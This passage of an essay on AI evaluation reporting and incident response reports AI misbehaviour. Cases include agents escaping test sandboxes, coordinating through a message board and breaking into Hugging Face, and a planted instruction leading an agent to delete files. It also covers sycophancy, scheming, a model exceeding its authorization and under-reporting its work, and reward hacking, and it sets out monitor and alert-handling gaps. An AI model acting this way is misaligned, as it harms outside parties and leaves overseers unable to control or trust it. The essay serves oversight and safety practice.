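| What would invalidate this | Further training after snapshot 14, or a change to the filters or file tools. |
| Action requested | Ito decides by 20 March whether to block such deletions, then sends the laboratory the new version for the same 80 tasks. |

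The report states the conditions so that readers don't apply the result too widely. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much outside the specific settings of a test. The evidence includes a comparison because Heron might have deleted files even without the planted instruction. The problem would then have a different cause and need a different repair.

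It helps to separate confidence that a problem exists from confidence about how often it occurs. Eleven failures in 80 runs leave little doubt that Heron can do this, but they give only a rough idea of the rate. Even if Heron had passed all 80 runs, the true failure rate could still have been almost 4%, which would mean a lot of deleted files across thousands of customers. For capability tests, OpenAI advises evaluators to call a score a lower bound if performance is still improving when the budget runs out.

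Other templates would add useful information about the testers. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it analysed left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access to the model. It proposes reporting these alongside the scope, the methods and any review of the work. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for developers' own reports, starting with chemical and biological tests. They want reports to explain how the developer obtained the results and how those results influence decisions.

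Evaluators haven't settled on a common report format. According to the UK AI Security Institute, members of the international network couldn't agree on how flexible report templates should be, because evaluations vary so much. A reasonable compromise would be to require the seven headings in Marsh's finding and let evaluators decide what to put under them, since a biology test and a network test need different evidence but someone has to act on the results of both.

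### What hospitals found when they standardised handoffs

Hospitals have tried something similar when one doctor hands patients over to another at the end of a shift. Under I-PASS, a format described in *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, the outgoing doctor says how ill each patient is, summarises the case, lists what remains to be done, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats back the main points, a step called *synthesis by the receiver*.

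In a 2014 study, Starmer and colleagues introduced the I-PASS handoff method in nine training programmes for doctors in the United States and Canada, and compared results before and after. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (avoidable harm to patients) fell by 30%, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* gives the starting rates as 24 errors and four preventable adverse events per 100 admissions, though it puts the fall in errors at 26%. That is roughly six fewer errors and one fewer preventable adverse event per 100 admissions.

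A before-and-after study can't show that I-PASS caused the whole improvement. Staffing or software may have changed during the same months, the doctors may have gained experience, or they may have taken more care because researchers were counting errors. A comparison with similar hospitals that didn't adopt I-PASS would have been useful. The doctors received training and an electronic tool along with the format, so the study can't show how much the format contributed.

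Later work suggests that the habit can last, but the evidence of benefit to patients is weaker. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 handoffs at several centres before the change and for up to 18 months afterwards. Eight of the nine elements measured had improved by the end, but outcomes such as readmissions and urinary infections did not differ significantly. The study may have been too small to detect a modest effect, or the better handoffs may not have made patients healthier.

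People also stop using a format if it is inconvenient. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* says the most evident limitation of I-PASS is maintaining compliance. It describes a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which an electronic tool raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96%. An evaluator could build the seven headings into the system its testers already use to record results.

The hospital effect may not be the same size in AI evaluation. Doctors on successive shifts work for the same hospital, hand over patients daily and want the same outcome. Marsh and Ito work for different organisations, exchange findings only occasionally and must respect confidentiality. Ito's employer may also prefer a milder finding.

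A written report has no equivalent of synthesis by the receiver, but adding one would still take little effort. Ito could reply to Marsh with a short summary of the finding and what happens next. If Ito wrote that "Heron deletes the wrong files 14% of the time", Marsh could explain, before Ito's engineers spent a week repairing the wrong thing, that this happened only when a document contained a planted instruction.

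## Getting findings answered before a release decision

Once Ito and Marsh agree on what the finding means, the developer has to answer it before Heron's launch, which is due on 30 March. The record might look like this (the details are again invented):

| Date | Step | What the record says |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Receipt | Ito confirms the report and sends Marsh a summary |
| 13 March | Severity | High, because customers can lose files for good and the attack takes little skill |
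| 13 March | Owner | Ito, with Sand as deputy |
| 18 March | Response | Fix: Heron must ask before deleting anything outside the chosen folder |
| 24 March | Retest | No deletions in the same 80 tasks, but in 40 new ones Heron overwrites files three times |
| 25 March | Response | Fix: Heron must ask before changing anything outside the folder |
| 27 March | Retest | No failures in all 120 tasks |
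| 27 March | Closure | Marsh confirms the repair for snapshot 16, and Ito sends Chen a written closure |

The developer could instead restrict Heron by launching it without file tools, or accept the risk and warn customers. Ito could also reject the finding as mistaken. Rejection is the easiest way to clear a list of findings, so Ito should have to give Marsh the reasons, and Marsh should be able to take any objection to Chen.

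The 40 new tasks matter because engineers who know the original 80 can make Heron pass them without removing the weakness. Marsh's team is well placed to write the new tasks because it understands the flaw and has no stake in the repair looking good.

### Who may accept the remaining risk

Even with no failures in 120 tasks, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.5%. Someone has to accept that risk, and in the Heron map that person is Chen, who can block the release. Marsh can't accept it, because the laboratory isn't responsible for Heron. Ito can estimate the risk and recommend a decision.

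The team that wants to ship shouldn't close a finding alone, even if everyone on it is honest. Its members have worked towards the launch for months, and they may share the assumption that let the flaw through. But they also know the product best, and an outsider who loses nothing from a delay may insist on repairs that achieve little. A sensible compromise is for the team to propose an answer and for someone else to approve it.

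Chen probably wants to launch too, so for severe findings the developer could require a second signature from a separate risk executive of the kind the EU Code describes. If the two disagree, the board committee that oversees risk can decide. Both should also approve any reduction in a finding's severity, since calling a severe risk "moderate" is often a way of accepting it without saying so.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

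OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, even though some of its own testers had misgivings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how this happened. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

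The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score the model is trained to raise. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly dealt with harm by malicious users. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

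OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model. But nobody had arranged to bring this knowledge into the release process, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

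The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How a warning loses to numbers

The decision is easy to understand. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that OpenAI's process produces hundreds of signals before a release, and notes that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. Testers can also start to doubt themselves because it is hard to say exactly what is odd about a model.

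A good test result is evidence against a fault only if the fault would have made the result worse. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that an update has a serious fault, and that testers are three times as likely to feel uneasy about a faulty update as about a sound one. If the testers feel uneasy, the chance rises to 25%. If an evaluation gives the same score with or without the fault, a good score leaves the chance at 25%, and more good scores of the same kind don't lower it.

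The A/B test may have misled OpenAI on this question. As OpenAI acknowledges, people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so a sycophantic version could get better ratings than a sound one. The measures in OpenAI's A/B tests also include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had just trained the model to get good ones. The training and the test could therefore go wrong in the same way, which makes this another common-cause failure.

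Numbers are also more practical, because a manager can compare a score with the previous version's but can't tell from "it feels off" what to repair. By the standard of Marsh's report, the testers' warning lacked a clear claim and a requested action. That was a reason to investigate it further, and a small experiment might have been enough. OpenAI could have shown experts 40 pairs of answers, one from each version, without saying which was which, and asked which answer in each pair they would be less happy for a user to receive. If they picked the new version's answer in 30 pairs, luck alone would produce a count at least that high only about once in 900 tries.

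One well-known failure doesn't show that testers' impressions should generally prevail. Any new version feels different, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers were uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Companies could easily record this and use it to judge how much weight to give the next warning.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and list known limitations even for small updates. These changes address the cause quite well, but the published plan doesn't specify whom an uneasy tester should tell, who would block a launch, or how strong a qualitative warning must be.

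### Testing, repairing and testing again

Outside testers have had more success when they could stay involved through several repairs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutes attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, programs that detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the classifiers.

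Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually. But when the testers developed a universal jailbreak that escaped its usual detection, Anthropic restructured the whole safeguard system to deal with similar attacks too. Ito faced the same choice after Heron passed the old tasks and failed new ones. A patch is quicker, but a redesign may save several more rounds of testing. When Anthropic published its account, it was still using another universal jailbreak, produced by an automated system, to guide improvements.

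The institutes had unusually good access. Anthropic gave them prototype safeguards, models with and without protection, a list of known vulnerabilities and the classifiers' live scores. During critical phases the teams were in contact every day. A tester with this much access can quickly learn whether a fix works.

The account comes from Anthropic, though, and doesn't report how many findings there were, how long repairs took, what the retests showed or whether an open finding ever delayed a launch. It is good evidence that repeated testing improves safeguards, but weaker evidence about what happens when a repair isn't ready in time.

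### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic handled another outside finding less thoroughly. It hired Apollo Research to test an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied. It didn't think the model could cause a catastrophe this way, but advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

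Anthropic published this advice in its system card for the model and called the increase over an earlier model highly concerning. It had seen much the same behaviour itself. It believed the main cause was that the checkpoint was too obedient to harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model. Anthropic discovered it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing such prompts. It restored the data and made several other changes to training.

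However, Anthropic released the model without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. Based on its own tests of similar situations, Anthropic believed that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. A commenter in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it strange that Anthropic did not bring Apollo back, but thought companies that admit no such risks were far worse. *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives another reason for a retest. Auditors who find many obvious faults have no time to look for subtle ones, and may blame the obvious faults for behaviour that has a different cause.

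Apollo Research later tested the released model and reported the results in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. It counted how often the model schemed, for example by deceiving its developers to reach a goal. The released model schemed about half as often as the early checkpoint when the prompt gave it no goal or a goal without emphasis. When the model was told that nothing but the goal mattered, the rate wasn't significantly different from the checkpoint's.

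Anthropic was therefore partly right. But if obedience to prompts was the main cause, one might have expected the clearest improvement where the prompt was most forceful. Perhaps the new training taught the model to refuse harmful instructions but didn't affect its response to forceful instructions about harmless goals, such as promoting renewable energy. Apollo could have raised this question before the launch if it had rerun its tests.

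Apollo Research is still unsure whether its advice was sound or too cautious. It didn't know how Anthropic had trained the checkpoint or which safeguards would surround the released model. It has since said that it should have recommended finding the cause of the scheming and doing more safety training before deployment. That would have been much more useful, because Anthropic would have known what it had to do before deploying. "Don't deploy this model" leaves the developer to decide when a later version is different enough for the advice to no longer apply.

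### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can also answer a finding by cancelling a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done (quoted in Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said safety and alignment always involve a trade-off (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026).

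Other details come from the Wall Street Journal, which first reported the decision, and from outlets that repeated its report. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations. The model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Many headlines and summaries called it deceptive. Rai attributes that description to OpenAI, citing the Wall Street Journal, but the direct quotes from the company are milder.

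The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Users would probably have liked this improvement, which makes the decision more impressive than if the model had been worse all round. OpenAI also announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, when it had a strong reason to have something new to show. The company was under heavy scrutiny after its agents' break-ins that summer, which may have made caution easier. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI treats the decision as separate from its pause in training that month.

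Cancelling a release doesn't close the finding if the next version has the same weakness. OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new version performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

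That sounds related to one of the problems with GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have fixed most of that problem and accepted the rest, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't show how much the new version improved on GPT-6.1. A written record closing the finding could have listed the two failed evaluations, the new version's results on them, and who accepted the remaining problem.

### Three rules for the deadline

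Developers also need a rule for findings still open on launch day. The rule determines what happens if nobody decides, so it matters most when people are tired or can't agree.

| Rule | If nobody decides | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless blocked | The model goes out | Leave a warning unanswered |
| Block unless closed | The model waits | Reject findings or lower their severity |
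| Named acceptance with an expiry date | The model waits | Renew acceptances without new evidence |

*Release unless blocked* is quick, and a false alarm rarely causes delay because someone has to find it convincing first. That suits minor findings, such as an occasional clumsy answer. But the worried person has to persuade a busy manager close to the deadline, and the release goes ahead if nobody responds. OpenAI did discuss its testers' unease about GPT-4o, but the burden of proof was on the testers, who had only an impression to set against good scores. The rule also gives testers a reason to exaggerate, because moderate findings rarely stop a launch.

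*Block unless closed* puts the burden on the people who want to launch. It would have stopped the GPT-4o update if someone had recorded the testers' unease as a finding, but it would also stop many harmless releases. If a model has 20 findings and each has a 95% chance of being closed in time, the chance that all of them are is only 36%. Applying the rule to just the three most severe findings raises that chance to 86%. Without a limit like this, staff under pressure will soon learn to reject findings, and testers may stop reporting small ones.

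Delaying a release can be worthwhile even if the finding is probably a false alarm. Suppose that releasing a faulty model does 20 times as much harm as a week's delay, and that a week is long enough to find and repair the fault. The delay is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 5%. At the 25% chance in the earlier example, it is clearly worthwhile, although three out of four such delays would prove unnecessary. Managers need to expect this, or they will stop blocking releases after a few false alarms.

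*Named acceptance with an expiry date* lets a model be released with an open finding if a particular person signs for it. Suppose the overwriting problem in Heron were still there on 27 March. Chen and the risk executive could accept it until 17 April, for 50 customers who keep backups. If Ito hadn't closed the finding by then, Reyes would switch off the file tools. This avoids an all-or-nothing choice, and people find it harder to sign for a risk than to let a deadline pass.

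The person who signs may still be under pressure to launch, and a signature doesn't protect customers from the flaw. The expiry date can also become a formality, so each renewal should require new evidence, and the restriction should take effect automatically if nobody renews. The rule doesn't work for a model like gpt-oss that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw the copies.

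Heron's developer could use all three rules, depending on severity. Minor findings wouldn't delay the launch unless someone blocked it. Findings that could cause serious but limited harm would need closure or a dated acceptance with two signatures. Those that could cause large-scale or irreversible harm would have to be closed. The categories, like the responsibility map, are best agreed before testing starts.

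Setting the deadline for findings a week before the launch would also help. In the Heron record, the last retest finished on a Friday and the launch was on Monday. If Heron had failed again, Ito would have had one weekend to repair it, and Chen would have had to choose between cancelling the launch and accepting a risk that nobody had had time to measure.

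## Getting an alert to someone who can stop the system

Ito had two weeks to deal with the laboratory's finding about Heron, but an alert about a running agent may need an answer within minutes, often at night and from someone who knows little about the test. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's staff noticed several times that agents were doing things their tests didn't allow. The agents still broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't realise until a week after the break-in ended.

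### Eight weeks of warnings

The agents that broke in were taking cyber tests, mainly ExploitGym, in which an agent must find a way to exploit flawed software. OpenAI meant them to work alone and without internet access, but let them download software packages from an internal server called Artifactory. In May, agents in training had begun to leave notes for one another on that server. One agent asked for a missing file, and others found the notes and added their own. Some agents also used the server to reach the internet.

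According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent using the board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whom the team told. Whoever ran the training could presumably have stopped it, but the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board in early July. The May sighting may have been the most valuable warning, because the models were still learning. The agents that rebuilt the board in July had been in training while the first one existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when their proper tools failed. If OpenAI had stopped the training in May, the models might not have learned these habits.

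On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. The on-call responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a stepping stone to other machines. They advised that the run didn't need to stop. They apparently didn't find out that agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before. Their findings about the message board didn't reach the people who led the next response.

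Heavy use by the agents crashed the server late on 4 July. The next day responders found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shut the server down, revoked the agents' credentials, built a replacement and told the server's maker about the flaw. The response leaders could probably have kept the cyber tests closed for longer. But they didn't know that the agents had been organising themselves, so they dealt with the break-in without finding out why so many agents had taken part. The tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC an agent reached the internet again, and by the following afternoon the agents had a new message board.

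The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI does not describe any alert of its own during those three days.

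When Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggests a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted, openly available one, but not a developer's own test. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

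Hugging Face had described thousands of actions from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", apparently run with software built for security research. This description also fits a large cyber test fairly well. Someone at OpenAI who knew about the sighting in May and the alert in June might have searched the company's network records for traffic to Hugging Face, but the person who made contact on 17 July may not have known about either.

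The next alert came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert, and took over a machine in OpenAI's research network.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two, and had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Until then, each company had only part of the evidence. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

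Stopping everything took even longer. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of internal models that had driven the attack, but on 29 July they found and shut down another copy. A responder with the authority to stop a model therefore also needs a list of everywhere it is running.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and most of the attack on Hugging Face also happened on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

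### Three weak warnings can make a strong one

Suppose there is a 1% chance that agents are systematically escaping from their tests, and that a certain kind of warning is five times as likely if they are as if they aren't. Someone who sees one such warning should raise their estimate to about 5% and might reasonably let the tests continue, but someone who sees three independent warnings should raise it to about 56%.

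The numbers are invented, and OpenAI's warnings weren't fully independent because they concerned the same server. But the team in May, the on-call staff in June and the leaders in July could each have made a defensible decision with what they knew, even though one person with all the information would have stopped the tests. A developer could give responders that information by keeping a single log of unauthorised behaviour by agents and requiring every responder to search it before closing an alert.

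Classifying events differently can also keep warnings apart. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI treated its agents' use of the wiki as misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Only the break-in went through the conventional incident response, and SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI finds the distinction increasingly hard to maintain.

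On 5 July, security engineers wanted to know how the agents had got in. Alignment researchers would probably have asked why the agents did it and whether they would try again after the repair. Both teams should therefore hear about any agent that exceeds its permissions, and they can decide how to classify the incident later.

### Was the June decision reasonable?

Anyone judging the 27 June decision today knows what happened two weeks later. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened, can make people unfair to whoever was on duty.

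The on-call staff had some good reasons to let the run continue. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan networks. The staff had linked the alert to activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and there is no sign that they knew of any harm to outsiders. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its staff had dismissed without bad consequences. If there were hundreds, this one may not have stood out.

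However, one argument for stopping the run doesn't rely on hindsight. OpenAI wanted to measure what each agent could do alone, and it couldn't do that cleanly once agents were exchanging notes. Stopping would have lost less useful data than it seemed, because some of the results were already unreliable. The responders had also investigated and correctly worked out what the agents were doing, so they had more than an ambiguous signal to act on.

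Stopping the tests earlier might not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI did shut down the server eight days later, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. An earlier stop would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to find out why the agents were cooperating, or had kept the tests shut down until it could contain the agents better.

OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on the same day, and the summary is more critical of the company than the technical report. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes "should" instead of "could". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, is stronger than either, since OpenAI doesn't claim that an earlier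 response would have prevented the attack.

A fairer test would give responders at other companies the evidence that OpenAI's staff had on 27 June, mixed with alerts that proved unimportant. If most responders would have stopped the run, the decision was poor by the standards of the time. If few would have, OpenAI mainly needs a different rule.

The failure to escalate is harder to defend than the decision to continue the run. The on-call staff could have let it continue and still sent one message telling the alignment researchers and the head of incident response that supposedly isolated agents had built a message board. The leaders would then have known on 5 July that they were dealing with more than a faulty server.

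### When there are too many alerts to read

Someone at OpenAI investigated the alert in June, but in a busier system it might have stayed in a queue. Suppose a monitor watches 100,000 runs, of which 10 are dangerous. It catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It then raises 9 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are true.

If the reviewers have time for 100 alerts and pick them at random, they will see about two of the true ones on average, and about one time in seven they will see none. A developer could truthfully report that its monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs, even though its staff usually discover only about 20%.

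Here is how some alternatives compare if reviewers recognise every true alert they read. The new percentages in the second row are also invented.

| Approach | Dangerous runs found or stopped, out of 10 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Read 100 alerts at random | about 2 | 409 alerts stay unread |
| Raise the threshold, so that the monitor catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.1%, then read 100 | 6 or 7 | Three dangerous runs raise no alert |
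| Keep the old threshold and read the 100 highest-scoring alerts | 6 or 7 | Two or three true alerts stay in the queue |
| Read all 509 alerts | 9 | Needs five times as many reviewers |
| Stop every flagged run automatically | 9 | 500 harmless runs stop too |

Raising the threshold and ranking the alerts have nearly the same effect, because both direct reviewers to the runs the monitor scores highest. Ranking is usually better because the other alerts remain available if reviewers have spare time or a later discovery makes one of them look more serious. Neither method helps if the monitor gives dangerous runs low scores.

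More reviewers would find more of the dangerous runs, but the work is slow and dull. At ten minutes an alert, 100 alerts take about 17 hours and all 509 take about 85. Only about one alert in 57 is true, so reviewers will get used to dismissing alerts and may dismiss a true one. If they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the true alerts, they will find seven dangerous runs instead of nine after reading all 509.

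Automatic stopping is the only approach in the table that doesn't depend on how quickly people read. It interrupts 0.5% of harmless runs, which matters little in a test that staff can restart but matters more if the agent is halfway through moving a customer's data. A good compromise is to pause every flagged run, save its state, and have people review the paused runs in order of their scores to decide whether each may continue. A slow review then wastes computing time instead of giving a dangerous agent more time to act.

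The example treats every run as separate, but at OpenAI hundreds of agents were doing similar things through the same server. Reviewers can catch this kind of problem more easily if the system groups alerts by machine or test. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion in a similar way. Its detection system uses language models to sort security signals, and the connection between several signals exposed the attack.

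None of these approaches would find the tenth dangerous run, because the monitor never flagged it. Only a better monitor or a second, different one could catch it.

### Correct alerts that people dismissed

Human reviewers at Anthropic rejected correct alerts, although these were about training tasks rather than live attacks. Anthropic trains its models in *reinforcement learning environments*, which are automatically scored tasks. A faulty environment may reward cheating or contain a task that the model can't solve honestly. Anthropic has found that such faults contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour, so it uses automated monitors to check the environments, and people decide what to do about those the monitors flag.

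By spring 2026 the company was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the pause it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from rewards for cheating to broken tasks, and let them back into training only after someone had fixed them.

Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correctly flagged environments as false positives, and those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened, how much it affected the models, or why the reviewers made the mistake. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

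The rarity of real problems is a poor excuse here. If 10% of environments are faulty, about 95% of the flags from a monitor as accurate as the one in the previous example would be correct. Anthropic's monitors may have been much less accurate, and reviewers who have seen many false alarms may stop trusting correct ones. Workload could also have contributed. The people who build an environment may also have a plausible explanation for anything odd about it.

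A developer can estimate how often reviewers dismiss correct flags by having a second person reread some of the dismissed flags without seeing the first reviewer's reasons. Suppose reviewers dismiss 400 flags in a month and the second person checks 50 at random. If 2 of the 50 are correct, there are probably about 16 correct flags among the 400. The developer can then decide whether to retrain the reviewers, improve the monitor or ask for two opinions before anyone dismisses a serious flag.

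For its riskier tests, Anthropic no longer waits for a person to step in. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, a program blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts someone. The reviewer can still make a mistake, but the model is already stopped during the review.

### OpenAI's new rules

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published new rules for alerts. The rules rely mainly on *chain-of-thought monitors*, programs that read a model's written reasoning along with its actions. OpenAI already had such monitors but wasn't running them on the tests that led to the break-in.

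The technical report lists nearly all of the following under "Changes made", although half of it was still in development.

| Rule | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitors cover training and tests in which the most capable models use tools | Required, with some work paused until it complies |
| Staff get a notification within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces | In use, with 30 minutes as a goal |
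| The most severe alerts page staff day and night, and those staff may end the experiment | In use |
| Paged staff pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In use, as an expectation |
| An evaluation ends automatically if nobody answers the page | Planned |
| Responders can find and stop every run of a given kind across the company | Planned |
| A list states which behaviour staff must escalate, and how severe it is | Planned |
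| Named teams have the right to pause, isolate, notify outsiders and approve a restart | Planned |

In June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the fourth rule, severe activity is now supposed to stop unless someone can show that the alert is false.

The difference would have mattered on 19 July. If the alert at 12:03 had taken the full 30 minutes to reach staff, and they had then spent 30 minutes failing to explain it, they would have paused the tests at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. But this assumes that the alert would have counted as severe under the rule, which isn't obvious because it came from an ordinary security tool that had detected unusual account activity.

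It is also unclear whether the rule would have stopped the run on 27 June. The responders that day had a true alert that they considered harmless. If "false positive" means that the event didn't happen, they would have had to pause the run. If it can also mean that the event happened but isn't worrying, they could still have let the run continue. OpenAI should say which meaning it intends, since responders will be tempted to choose the second when a pause is expensive.

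The planned list of behaviours could solve this problem. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The on-call staff had found such coordination in June, and the list would have required them to escalate it regardless of how dangerous they thought it was. The planned decision rights would fill another gap, because OpenAI hasn't explained who approved the restart on 7 July or what that person had to know before approving it.

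OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also replayed a small set of cases in which an internal model had misbehaved, and judged that everything its new system missed was of low severity. These exercises test whether a monitor notices a problem, so they can't show whether anyone would have stopped the run, which is where the response failed in June.

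### A live test in September

On 20 September 2026, another Sunday, an agent in training that wasn't supposed to have live internet access reached a public chatbot. Its search tool had failed to find the answer to a question, so the agent sent the chatbot 18 questions about the task and about other ways to get online. Because the harm seems to have been small, the incident is a useful test of the new rules.

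The monitor detected the behaviour in about 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert about three minutes later, according to Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה*, an Israeli news report. But the training run continued for about another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. An escape to the internet presumably counts as severe, and if the 30-minute rule applied, the pause came about two hours late.

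Staff had expected the run to stop automatically. When it didn't, they were confused about whether it should have been stopped, according to OpenAI's incident report, cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) called this a failed kill switch in its headline, which is only partly right because staff could still stop the run themselves and eventually did.

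The automatic stop may even have slowed the responders down. If people expect a program to stop every dangerous run, they may assume that a run still going isn't dangerous. Sagan's warning about guards who relax because they count on other guards also applies to people who count on machines. Responders should therefore be able to see whether the automatic stop has worked, and should stop the run by hand if it hasn't.

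The planned rule for unanswered pages wouldn't have helped either, because someone did answer. A timer that ends when a person acknowledges an alert only confirms that someone received it. It would be safer to let the timer continue until that person records a decision, and to stop the run if the timer expires first.

Afterwards, OpenAI abandoned the training of that model and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences again. This was a clear improvement on July, when it restarted cyber tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. But one incident can't show how often the alert system works, and OpenAI hasn't published how many severe alerts it gets or how long staff usually take to decide.

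### Rules that still work at night

Heron's developer could avoid several of these problems by agreeing on its rules before launch. Novak's team watches the monitors, and Farah leads incident response with Kim as deputy.

| What the monitor detects | What happens at once | Who decides, and by when | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron tries something once and the system blocks it | Heron continues | Novak's analyst, within a day | The alert goes to Ito, who owns the risk |
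| Heron gets past a limit in one customer's account | That agent pauses | The analyst on duty, within 30 minutes | The agent stays paused |
| Agents in several accounts get past the same limit, or one reaches an outside system without permission | All agents with that version pause | Farah or Kim, within an hour | They stay paused |

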